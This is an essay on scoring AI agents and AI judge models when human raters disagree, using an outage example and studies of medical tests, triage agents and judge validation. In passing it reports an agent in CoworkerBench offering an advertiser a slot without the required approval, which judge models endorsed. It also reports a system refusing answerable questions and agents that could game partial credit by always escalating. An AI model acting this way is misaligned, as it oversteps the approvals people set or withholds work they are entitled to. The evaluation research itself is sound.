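Scoring against the majority vote gives an agent full credit for matching it, whether the engineers split 5–3–2 or 10–0. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring the agent against each rater separately and averaging the results. The second row of the table shows this average for the outage.

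If raters' differing judgments are all valid, even one randomly chosen rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent agrees with people. A majority vote can distort that estimate. Suppose 60% of engineers think a rollback is acceptable, and the agent also rates it acceptable. The agent agrees with 60% of engineers, but it will match the majority of a random panel of three 65% of the time, and that figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

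The distortion can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten outages each have two possible actions. In four of them, 90% of engineers prefer the same action, and in the other six they split 55% to 45%. Agent A takes the majority's action only in the six close cases, and agent B only in the four clear ones. A therefore matches the majority more often than B, but it agrees with a randomly chosen engineer only 37% of the time, compared with 63% for B, because 90% of engineers preferred the other action in each of A's four mismatches.

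This method is less suitable when there is one right answer and a mistake does the same harm however obvious it was. In that case, the evaluator should find out the answer, for example from the engineers' later diagnosis of the fault. Resnick and colleagues show that if nobody ever learns the answer, no panel size is guaranteed to give the right score. Knowing the raters' error rate doesn't solve the problem. If raters are right 90% of the time, a perfect system will match them 90% of the time, but so will a system that is right only 80% of the time and repeats all their mistakes.

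### Partial credit in medicine's script concordance test

Medical schools have long had to mark answers on which experts disagree. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short case, a possible diagnosis or action, and a new fact. For example, a doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung is considering a CT scan, then learns that the elderly patient has had kidney trouble. The examinee rates how the new fact affects the argument for the scan, from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour).

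Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe the usual scoring. Experienced doctors take the test individually, and the credit for an answer is

credit = number of panel members who chose the answer / number who chose the most popular answer

If 15 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, these answers earn 1, 0.13 and 0.07 respectively. For the outage, R earns 5/5, W 3/5 and S 2/5. Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 members for important exams and report little benefit from more than 20.

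The most serious criticism comes from Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*. They reanalysed scores from an earlier test and found that an examinee who marked 0 for every question would have outscored most of those who used the scale properly. Avoiding −2 and +2 also raised scores considerably. They conclude that this kind of scoring "cannot be recommended".

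An examinee who always marks 0 can outscore one who correctly judges the direction of every answer. Suppose a panel of ten answers two questions. On the first, three members choose 0, five choose +1 and two choose +2. On the second, three choose 0, five choose −1 and two choose −2. An examinee who marks 0 both times earns 3/5 on each question, or 60%. One who marks +2 and −2 has both directions right but earns 2/5 on each, or 40%.

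Agents have a similar safe middle answer, which is to wait, escalate or ask for more evidence. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested agents on moderation and refund decisions in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* The right action scores 1, and an acceptable alternative, such as escalating to a human, scores 0.8. This reasonably distinguishes a cautious answer from a harmful one. But if escalation were acceptable in every task, an agent that always escalated would score 80%, and none of the eight models scored above 76.7% in any of the three domains. To find out how much the 0.8 mattered, Sakib and colleagues also scored the models under stricter and looser rules. Evaluators who give partial credit should do the same and report the score an agent would get by always giving the safe answer.

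Panel-weighted credit also depends on who sits on the panel. *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* compares the same 985 students' scores against different panels of 20. Their median score was 69.1 against trainee doctors, 67.1 against less experienced physicians and 65.4 against experienced ones. These scores measure agreement with a particular panel's opinion. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, acknowledges this about its own scores.

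*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* tested four language models on 750 questions from these tests. The best, GPT-4o, scored 63.6%, below senior trainees and fully qualified doctors. Some of the gap between models and doctors could come from how readily each uses the ends of the scale. All four models are now old, but the benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026) includes the same questions for testing newer ones.

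*ER-Reason* (2025) uses only three emergency physicians because the work is specialised and slow. With so few, the usual formula becomes very coarse. If all three choose different points on a five-point scale, an agent earns full credit for matching any of them.

### Penalties for dangerous actions

An average can hide a serious objection. If nine engineers accept a rollback and the tenth thinks it will destroy payment records, the 90% acceptance rate makes the rollback look safe. The evaluator can therefore ask raters to mark any action that could do serious harm.

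In the outage, suppose that the three engineers who accept only waiting mark a rollback as dangerous because it could damage records. One of the two who accept only a rollback marks waiting as dangerous because customers have no service. Nobody marks a restart. A simple score is

score = share who accept the action − λ × share who consider it dangerous

where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, R scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, W scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and S scores 0.2, as in the table.

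The choice of λ can change which action ranks first. If the evaluator starts from first choices instead of acceptance, R, W and S all tie at 0.2 when λ is 1. A smaller λ ranks rolling back first, and a larger one ranks restarting first, although only two engineers would choose it. The evaluator should therefore set λ before seeing the agents' results, based on how serious the harm would be. A warning needs a reason that others can check, or one nervous rater could block every action.

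Scoring should also penalise an agent for leaving out needed actions. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 medical cases for benefit and harm, with three ratings for each action. A system loses credit for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a needed one, and loses more when the harm is more severe. The individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Penalising only harmful recommendations would have missed most of these errors and favoured systems that recommend very little.

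Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical system that always does nothing and found that it could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. For outages, the equivalent is an agent that always waits. Comparing another agent's score with this baseline shows how much that agent's interventions add.

### Distances between distributions

The table uses the Manhattan distance, as in the competition to predict disagreement. An agent that always rolls back gets |1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.2| = 1.0. The copying agent gets 0, the best possible distance, although engineers would accept its action only 53% of the time, compared with 80% for an agent that always waits.

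That perfect score also requires many runs. In a single run, the copying agent takes one action, and its average distance is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.24, which is worse than always rolling back. The agent's rank therefore depends on how many times the evaluator runs it.

Distances between distributions make more sense for an agent that predicts how engineers' opinions will divide. One suitable measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent gave to each rater's actual answer. Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is the true split. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 50% R, 30% W and 20% S scores 1.03 on the outage, and an overconfident forecast of 80%, 10% and 10% scores 1.26. The evaluator can ask the agent for both an action and a forecast, then score the action by acceptance and the forecast by cross-entropy.

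### Agreement above the human level

Evaluators often compare a system's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. In the outage, two engineers make the same first choice only 31% of the time, while an agent that always rolls back matches an engineer's first choice 50% of the time. An agent can therefore exceed human agreement by always giving the most popular answer, without understanding the outage.

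This advantage is general because the chance that two random raters agree is an average of the shares who chose each answer, weighted by those same shares. That average cannot exceed the largest share, so an agent that always gives the most popular answer agrees with raters at least as often as a typical rater does, and more often whenever the answers are unevenly divided. In the outage example, part of the gap comes from the small panel, since each engineer is compared with only the nine others while the agent is compared with all ten. In a large group with the same split, two engineers would agree 38% of the time.

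A fairer comparison scores the agent and each engineer against the same colleagues. An engineer who chose a rollback agrees with four of the other nine, and the agent agrees with the same four. The agent's higher average comes entirely from comparisons with engineers who chose something else.

Resnick and colleagues suggest measuring a system by its *rater equivalence*, the size of the smallest panel of people whose combined answer scores higher than the system. In a large group that splits like the ten engineers, one engineer agrees with another 38% of the time. If three engineers vote and break ties at random, their answer matches a fourth engineer's about 40% of the time. Larger panels approach 50% but never pass it, so no panel can beat an agent that always rolls back. A high rater equivalence therefore shows that an agent is good at finding the answer a large panel would give. To show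 that the agent's judgment is better than people's, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as outcomes over many outages or facts that the engineers missed.

### An agent that triages readings from patients at home

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong claim of this kind. The study tested an agent that checks the blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients with chronic illnesses send from home. The agent grades each reading as an emergency (contact the patient within 60 minutes), urgent (within 24 hours), something to monitor (review within 14 days) or not an issue. Six clinicians graded 500 readings from 340 patients, with three clinicians per reading.

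| Comparison | Same grade, average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians | 59.7% | 46.2–69.1% |
| A clinician and the agent | 62.1% | 50.4–68.0% |
| A clinician and their own earlier grade | 75.8% | 55–95% |

The clinicians agreed with themselves 16 percentage points more often than with one another, which suggests lasting differences in their standards. One clinician called 0.8% of readings emergencies and another 16%. But each clinician regraded only 20 readings, so the 75.8% self-agreement rate is imprecise. They also spent a median of only 7 to 28 seconds per reading, and more time might have made them more consistent.

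The 62.1% is good evidence that the agent's grades are about as close to a clinician's as another clinician's would be. The 2.4-point lead over human agreement is not evidence of better judgment, for the reason already given. The agent also wasn't simply giving the clinicians' most common grade for each reading. That would have matched a random clinician 78.7% of the time, because all three clinicians agreed on 42.8% of readings, two of the three agreed on 50.6%, and all three differed on 6.6%.

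Kim and colleagues also report that the agent detected 97.5% of emergencies (39 of 40) and the clinicians only 60% (24 of 40). For this comparison, the researchers left out one clinician at a time and used the readings on which the other two agreed. This is fair because the agent and the omitted clinician are scored against the same reference. However, the 40 cases come from only 24 readings, because the eight that all three clinicians called emergencies are counted three times each.

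The agent also readily graded readings as emergencies. Among the 467 readings with a majority grade, it called 56 emergencies, and the clinicians' majority agreed with 23 of them. Two physicians reviewed the 17 cases where the agent's grade was furthest above the majority's and decided, after discussion, that the majority's grade was too low in all of them. They could see the agent's reasoning, which may have persuaded them. No one did a similar review of the 38 readings that the agent graded lower than the majority did.

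All six clinicians were affiliated with AnsibleHealth, the company that runs the agent, and the study didn't track patient outcomes. It therefore supports the claim that the agent grades readings much as these clinicians do and misses few of the emergencies they agree on, but it can't show whether the extra alarms helped anyone.

The choice of reference mattered here too. Measured against the majority grade, the agent caught 88.5% of readings that needed action within a day and correctly passed over 85.7% of the rest. Measured against the most serious grade that any of the three clinicians gave, those figures were 80.0% and 92.0%. The agent's exact grade matched the majority 69.4% of the time, excluding the 33 readings where all three clinicians differed. A program that always answered "not an issue" would have matched 51.8% of the time.

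### Why contested items hide differences between systems

An agent can also seem as good as the experts because the reference is too uncertain to separate them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a simple model in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a share *p* of experts choose the majority answer to each yes-or-no question. Another expert from the same group, scored against the majority answer, then has an expected accuracy of *p*. A coin flip will be right half the time whatever *p* is. The expert therefore leads the coin flip by 40 percentage points when *p* = 0.9, but by only 10 when *p* = 0.6.

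Uncertainty also limits how high anyone can expect to score. If an expert has a probability *p* = 0.6 of answering each question correctly, the chance of getting 80 or more right out of 100 is about 1 in 60,000. With *p* = 0.9, the chance is about 99%.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists provided the reference, and the study compared three others with AI models. The table shows how accurately Google's Gemini 3 spotted medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

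| Reference radiologists who agreed | X-rays | Gemini 3 | Other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 62% | 67% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 72% | 98% |
| All X-rays | 500 | 72% | 93% |

The model was only five points behind on the X-rays that divided the reference radiologists most, but 26 points behind on those where all five agreed. A test made up mostly of divisive X-rays would have made the model look almost as good as a radiologist.

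Some of their evidence is weaker. For enlarged hearts, the model nearly equalled the radiologists overall (0.66 against 0.68 on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms) but did much worse than they did where the reference was unanimous (0.35 against 0.70). Only about six of those 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few images could have changed the result. In a second dataset, of mammograms, the researchers had no separate doctor to compare with the AI. They simulated one by picking from the same labels that made up the reference, so the simulated doctor was automatically correct whenever the two original doctors agreed.

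Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how many raters supported the majority answer, especially if the overall score is below 80%, which is a rule of thumb. The report should also give the number of items in each group, the number of ratings per item and how common each answer was. Unanimous items may be easier than the rest, and with only three raters some will be unanimous by chance.

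The contested items should stay in the report, with a score that allows for several good answers. Suppose there are 100 outages. In 50 clear ones, nine of the ten engineers choose a rollback and the same nine accept it. In the other 50, the engineers split as they did on the original outage. Agent A always rolls back, while Agent B rolls back in the clear outages and waits in the contested ones.

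| Score | Agent | Clear outages | Contested outages | All outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random engineer | A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| | B | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Share who accept the action | A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| | B | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The full table shows that A and B are equally good when the answer is clear, while the last column alone would suggest that A is better on one score and B on the other. A company choosing between them only has to decide whether it prefers the more popular action or the more widely accepted one when its engineers are divided.

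### Confidence intervals and clustered ratings

A confidence interval has to account for correlation between ratings of the same outage. If half of 200 ratings are favourable and the evaluator treats them all as independent, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If each outage has ten ratings, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the standard error rises to 6.8 points.

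The usual remedy, called a cluster bootstrap, is to resample whole groups when calculating the interval. For outages, the evaluator draws outages at random and keeps all the ratings of each one together. Wu and colleagues used this method because their 1,100 test items were versions of only 100 cases. In the triage study, the right unit to resample would have been the patient, since some patients sent several readings. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this clustering may break the assumption of independence.

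When comparing two agents, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores on each outage and then find the interval for the average difference. This removes the variation that comes from some outages being harder for both agents. The evaluator should first average repeated runs on the same outage, so that they don't count as extra outages.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

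Resampling outages doesn't test whether the result depends on a particular rater. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, show how to check for this. They compared two systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. MARO uses five language-model agents that plan, search, select, write and check. The simpler system searches once and writes an answer. Six reviewers scored the correctness of both systems' answers from 0 to 2 without knowing which system had written each one.

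| Reviewer | Questions rated | MARO's lead according to this reviewer | Overall lead without this reviewer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | +0.143 | +0.120 (−0.027 to 0.269) |
| 2 | 28 | +0.179 | +0.117 (−0.029 to 0.265) |
| 3 | 28 | +0.179 | +0.102 (−0.033 to 0.241) |
| 4 | 28 | −0.429 | +0.167 (0.035 to 0.303) |
| 5 | 28 | −0.214 | +0.154 (0.010 to 0.300) |
| 6 | 100 | +0.140 | +0.040 (−0.128 to 0.206) |

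Four reviewers favoured MARO and two favoured the simpler system. Across all six, MARO led by 0.117 (interval −0.023 to 0.258), so the two systems may be equally correct. Leaving out only reviewer 4 or only reviewer 5 would have made MARO's lead statistically clear. Leaving out reviewer 6 almost eliminates the lead, because that reviewer rated every question and supplied nearly half of the total weight.

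Reviewers 1 to 5 each rated a different policy area plus ten shared questions, so the split may have arisen because MARO was weaker on population and culture, the areas of reviewers 4 and 5, rather than because the reviewers had different standards. More shared questions would have helped to separate the two explanations. Evaluators should use this check only to see how fragile a result is, because dropping a rater for preferring a particular system would let the evaluator choose the winner.

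Small decisions about the ratings also affected the result. Reviewer 6 misunderstood part of the instructions and later rated ten questions again. With the original ratings, excluding eight that the reviewer had marked as impossible to assess, MARO's lead was 0.142 and its interval just excluded zero (0.004 to 0.283). Khoeurn and colleagues report both versions.

### Rankings under several scores

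A ranking is more convincing if it holds under reasonable changes to the method. Khoeurn and colleagues also had a judge model score the two systems and compared the results under 24 combinations of settings, such as which run they used and whether they counted unanswerable questions. MARO's lead on correctness ranged from −0.121 to +0.233, and its interval was above zero in only four of the 24. MARO's answers were more complete in all 12 combinations that tested completeness, and the human reviewers agreed (+0.367, with an interval from 0.250 to 0.491). The reviewers found the simpler system's answers easier to read. The conclusion that MARO gives more complete answers is therefore well supported, unlike the conclusion that it is more correct.

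An evaluator of an outage agent could rank the candidates by agreement with raters' first choices, by acceptance, and by acceptance with a penalty for dangerous recommendations. If the same agent wins each time, the choice of score doesn't matter much. If the winner changes, the report should state which score the company chose before the test, explain why, and include the other rankings. The evaluator should also repeat the ranking with each rater's labels separately, as in the DelegationBench audit.

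### When the agent should ask or offer options

Disagreement among raters sometimes means the agent should have asked rather than decided alone. But asking takes time, and an agent that asks about everything is of little use. Whether it should ask depends on why the raters disagree.

If most raters accept the same action, the agent can usually take it. Eight of the ten engineers accept waiting, so the agent can wait without asking permission. If the raters disagree because a fact is missing and the agent could look it up, it should do that first. Agents often fail to do this. In the refund tasks that Sakib and colleagues designed, the models opened only 27% to 51% of the pages with the required evidence. An agent that asks the user for something already in the order history shouldn't get full credit for asking.

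Asking makes sense when the answer depends on something only the user knows, such as a private deadline, or on priorities that only the user can set. A rough calculation shows when it is worth the delay. Let *a* be the share of raters who accept the best available action, as an estimate of the chance that this user will accept it. Let *c* be the cost of asking, on a scale where an acceptable action is worth 1 and an unacceptable one 0. If the user's reply always leads to an acceptable action, asking is worth 1 − *c* and acting at once is worth *a*, so the agent should ask when

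*c* < 1 − *a*

In the outage, *a* is 0.8 for waiting, so asking is worthwhile only if its penalty is below 0.2. If company rules forbid waiting, the best remaining action is a rollback, which half the engineers accept, so asking is worthwhile if its penalty is below 0.5. The calculation treats all unacceptable actions as equally bad. If one of them could destroy records, the agent should ask more readily. If nobody can reply in time, it should choose an action that is easy to undo.

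Offering options makes sense when the user has to weigh one priority against another. For example, the agent could usefully explain that a rollback will probably restore the service soonest but puts recent payment records at risk, while waiting protects them but prolongs the outage. If the choice depends on a fact, a conditional recommendation is better, such as "Roll back if the release left the database format unchanged; otherwise wait." Raters can judge that as a single recommendation.

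Evaluators can score this behaviour by adding "ask the user" and "offer options" to the list of actions that raters consider, and reporting how often the agent does each in clear cases and in contested ones. The MARO study shows why both rates are needed. Ten of its 100 questions had no answer in the reports. In the run that people rated, the simpler system declined all ten but also refused 18 of the 90 questions that did have answers. MARO refused none of those 90 outright, but on nine of the ten unanswerable questions it reported that the information was missing and then gave related information. For example, when asked for a city's 2024 budget for on-demand buses, it gave general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020.

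Khoeurn and colleagues counted such replies separately from refusals and answers, and evaluators should do the same. An agent can hedge by listing every possible action and leaving the user to choose. A list of options should therefore earn credit only if raters accept its options and it omits or warns about any they consider dangerous.

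## Using language models as raters

Every score described so far depends on ratings, which take people time and money to supply. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated office workdays. Each of 20 agent set-ups attempted 100 tasks three times, and the tasks had 566 checks in total. This required about 34,000 verdicts, so a judge model gave them. A judge model is useful only if its verdicts can replace people's, and when people disagree, the evaluator has to decide whose verdicts the model should match.

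### What the judge should reproduce

A judge's target could be one person's verdict, the majority's verdict, the whole distribution of opinion or the set of acceptable actions. Matching one person makes sense only if that person has the authority to decide. The other three targets suit a judge when they would suit an agent's reference. For most recommendations, the best target is the set of acceptable actions, which in the outage contains rolling back and waiting. For each action, the evaluator can ask the judge the same yes-or-no question that the engineers answered. Guerdan and colleagues define both this format and forced choice for judges as well as for people. A judge that the evaluator has checked only on forced choices may break ties differently from the engineers.

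Running one judge many times doesn't reproduce the distribution of human opinion. When the CoworkerBench judge graded 1,057 runs three times each, it gave the same overall verdict all three times on 98.1% of them. If ten engineers split 5–3–2 over an outage, a judge that consistent would give nearly the same answer in all ten runs. To get a distribution, the evaluator has to ask the judge to estimate what share of people would hold each opinion, then check those estimates against real ratings.

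### Comparing the judge with people

The basic check on a model judge is to have at least two people rate the same items without seeing its verdicts. The evaluator then compares how often the judge agrees with a person to how often two people agree with each other.

Barres and colleagues did this for 953 checks. One check was that an agent working as a TV programming director must not offer an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager approves it. Reviewers answered alone, then again after seeing the judge's rulings, and again after discussing them with each other. Cohen's kappa is in brackets.

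| Stage | Reviewer and judge agree | Two reviewers agree | Rulings that both reviewers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 93.1% (0.71) | 90.4% (0.61) | 20 |
| After seeing the judge's rulings | 96.3% (0.85) | 94.0% (0.76) | 6 |
| After discussion | 97.2% (0.89) | 98.7% (0.95) | 20 |

Only the reviewers' blind answers are independent evidence about the judge. Once the reviewers saw the judge's rulings, their answers moved towards those rulings, either because they noticed something they had missed or because they deferred to the judge. Discussion then settled most of the remaining disagreements between the reviewers, and the number of rulings that both rejected returned to 20. An evaluator who stopped at the second stage, before the discussion, would have concluded that the judge was almost never wrong.

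In the blind stage, the judge agreed with a reviewer more often than a second reviewer did. That is a good result, but it doesn't prove better judgment, since a rater who always gives the most popular answer would also beat a second reviewer on this measure.

The overall figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors, because most checks are passes. In the blind answers about the judge used in the final study, reviewers failed a check 234 times, and the judge had passed 29.5% of those checks. It had failed only 3.3% of the checks that reviewers passed. An agent must pass every check to complete a task, so an error on one check can change the overall verdict. In 150 runs, two reviewers agreed on every check after discussion. The judge had passed eight runs that they failed, or 11% of the 73 it had passed, and its overall verdict matched theirs on the rest. The reviewed runs came from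 only two agents, mostly on earlier versions of the tasks, so the rate may differ for other agents.

The judge did this well partly because it had written checks to apply. Barres and colleagues also gave five models 446 runs without the checks and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five answered no for only 22–38% of the runs that the judge had failed. In two runs, the programming director had offered the advertiser a slot without approval. The models approved of the agent's work in all 30 readings of those runs, and in 19 they described the offer and endorsed it. One model noted that the sales manager had not yet answered but added that "the slot is hers to schedule". The judge models in Im's study similarly passed forbidden changes. A judge of outage recommendations therefore needs the company's rules and the actions its engineers consider acceptable.

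### The alternative annotator test

An evaluator who compares two agreement figures must still decide how close they need to be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns that decision into a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a randomly chosen rater. The test needs at least three human raters and about 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the other raters who gave the same answer as the judge, and the share who gave the same answer as the omitted rater.
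2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the omitted rater's (ρ<sub>judge</sub>) and how often the rater's is at least as high as the judge's (ρ<sub>rater</sub>). A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether ρ<sub>judge</sub> > ρ<sub>rater</sub> − ε. The cost parameter ε allows the judge to be slightly worse because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat for every rater, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

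Suppose the judge chooses to roll back (R) for the outage. If the evaluator leaves out an engineer who chose to wait (W), five of the other nine engineers match the judge and two match the omitted engineer, so the judge is closer to the group. If the omitted engineer chose R, the judge and the engineer tie because each matches four of the other nine.

The value of ε can decide whether the judge beats an engineer. Suppose the judge is closer than a particular engineer on 15 of 100 outages, the engineer is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Then ρ<sub>judge</sub> is 0.80 and ρ<sub>rater</sub> is 0.85. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.059. With ε = 0.2, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.2)/0.059 = −2.5, and the judge beats the engineer (*p* < 0.01). With ε = 0.1, the statistic is −0.8 and the judge does not (*p* = 0.20). Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained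 raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that experts cost more to replace. A high ε is hard to justify for recommendations that could do serious harm, however expensive the engineers are.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An evaluator should therefore test the judge separately on each question it will answer.

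The test also favours one of the four targets. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for unordered answers always gives the majority's choice. In the outage, a judge that chooses R does at least as well as each of the ten engineers, while a judge that chooses W does at least as well as only five of them, even though eight accept waiting. To avoid this, the evaluator can run the test on the question "Is this action acceptable?" instead of on first choices.

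Passing also means less if the human raters are careless or unqualified, because a judge can easily beat them. The evaluator should therefore report who the raters were and how well they agreed.

### When different people rate different items

The test has to follow each rater across many items, which is impossible if hundreds of people each rate a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and the mixed panel, and repeats the process several hundred times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.40, alpha must fall by less than 0.06.

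Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%). With the best prompt for each, they passed in 95 (47.3%). The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasiveness. About 100 items were often enough.

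One dataset of small photographs also had correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the test works only if people agree with each other to some extent. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is above 0.2.

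A judge can also match the raters as a whole but not a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the raters together, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A failure may partly reflect a lack of data, since a single group supplies fewer ratings, but it still merits a closer look. A company that sells its agent to shops and banks should run the test separately on the engineers from each.

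Trying many prompts makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test of Calderon and colleagues to 103 criteria for grading students' answers, with an average of 56 combinations of model and prompt per criterion. Only 41.9% of the 5,787 combinations passed, but at least one passed on 87.4% of the criteria. An evaluator who picks the best of many judges should confirm the choice on new items.

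### Consistent judges and divided people

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) found that when several judge models give an item the same score, people do not necessarily agree on it. They had 14 models rate explanations of why a streaming service had recommended a film, on six qualities such as transparency and persuasiveness. They then chose 100 explanations, including some that the models had rated similarly and some that they had rated very differently. In a study with 216 participants, about 17 people rated each explanation on the same five-point scales.

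People disagreed about all of the explanations. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.079 for the explanations that models rated most consistently and 0.042 for those that models rated least consistently, and the difference was not significant. The contrast between models and people is clearest for the shortest type of explanation, where the standard deviation of the models' ratings was 0.55 in the consistent group and 0.80 in the inconsistent one, while people's was nearly the same in both (1.26 and 1.28).

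The low alphas are partly due to the design, because each participant saw only one type of explanation and similar items leave little real variation to agree about. The standard deviations aren't affected by this. The questions were also matters of taste, such as whether an explanation made someone want to watch a film, so people could reasonably disagree. The models were better at predicting averages. Both groups rated the same type of explanation lowest of the five, and the mean scores for the other four were within 0.1 of each other.

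### Can models predict where people will disagree?

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority answer was. This shows that disagreement between models indicates which items are hard for models, which may or may not be the items people disagree about.

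*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human coders on texts from published studies. For most of the small models tested, answers varied more between prompts on texts that had divided the human coders, though Mistral's varied less. The researchers also tested whether features of a text, such as hedged language, predict disagreement. Only length had a significant effect, and only on disagreement among the human coders.

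*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study by Ni and colleagues that found that, across several tasks, models generally struggle to predict disagreement. The best systems in the competition described earlier did better, but they had each rater's previous answers to learn from.

Language model judges do worse where human raters disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation. A judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 on turns where all five agreed, 0.80 where only a majority agreed, and 0.76 where no answer had a majority. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. An evaluator who validates a judge only on unanimous turns will therefore overestimate how well it handles the rest.

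### Panels of judges and shared mistakes

Some evaluators use several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out, which can happen only if the judges make different mistakes. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in software designs, uses nine judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on 1,000 items with gold labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A panel of *k* judges with average error correlation φ is worth

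*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. For nine judges, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/φ, or 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of those shared errors came from overusing the label "contradiction". Some of the 51 gold labels may themselves be wrong or contested, but such a strong common preference for one label suggests a shared bias.

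In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies score diagnoses from South African hospitals against reference diagnoses by expert doctors. The models' average score agreed with the expert doctors' scores better than a second panel of doctors did, although the models were consistently stricter. The study counted it as a severe error to rate a diagnosis as safe when the expert doctors had considered it dangerous. The three models made severe errors on 5.3%, 7.4% and 3.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, and their average did so on 4.2%, so the panel of models was no safer than its best member. The second panel of doctors had a rate of 16.7%, but this is based on few dangerous diagnoses because that panel rated only 30 diagnoses in total.

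Two of the disagreements between the doctors and the models show no fault in the models' judgment. In one, the doctors considered a stroke patient's age, which the models had not been given. In the other, the doctors marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis had included it.

Rouillard and colleagues corrected the strictness by fitting a rising curve from the models' scores to the doctors'. This kind of calibration works for a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient, but it can't reveal a problem the judge missed. For more varied opinions, the choice of models matters more than the instructions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, telling a model to imitate particular experts, based on their writing, changed its answers little, while answers differed much more between models from different companies.

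### Widening the interval

A confidence interval based only on the number of items ignores uncertainty about the judge's quality, as Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Judging LLMs*. Their method tests whether the ranking of systems stays the same under a range of assumptions about how good the judge is. Rankings stayed the same on many datasets but not all, and the method's intervals contained the true value much more often than the usual ones. They also give a mathematical reason why judges are more effective with two-level scores than with longer scales, which is another reason to ask judges whether an action is acceptable.

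For a single agent, an evaluator can make a simpler correction. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 1,000 recommendations. The usual 95% interval is 77.5% to 82.5%. Engineers have also rated a separate sample, in which the judge accepted 97 of 100 good recommendations and 9 of 30 bad ones. If *g* is the share of good recommendations that the judge accepts and *b* the share of bad ones, the true share of good recommendations is

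(0.80 − *b*) / (*g* − *b*) = (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.97 − 0.30) = 75%

Including the uncertainty in *g* and *b* widens the interval to roughly 66% to 83%. Even having the judge rate an unlimited number of recommendations would shrink the margin only from about 8 points to 7. Most of the uncertainty comes from having just 30 bad recommendations in the engineers' sample, so the evaluator should look for more of those.

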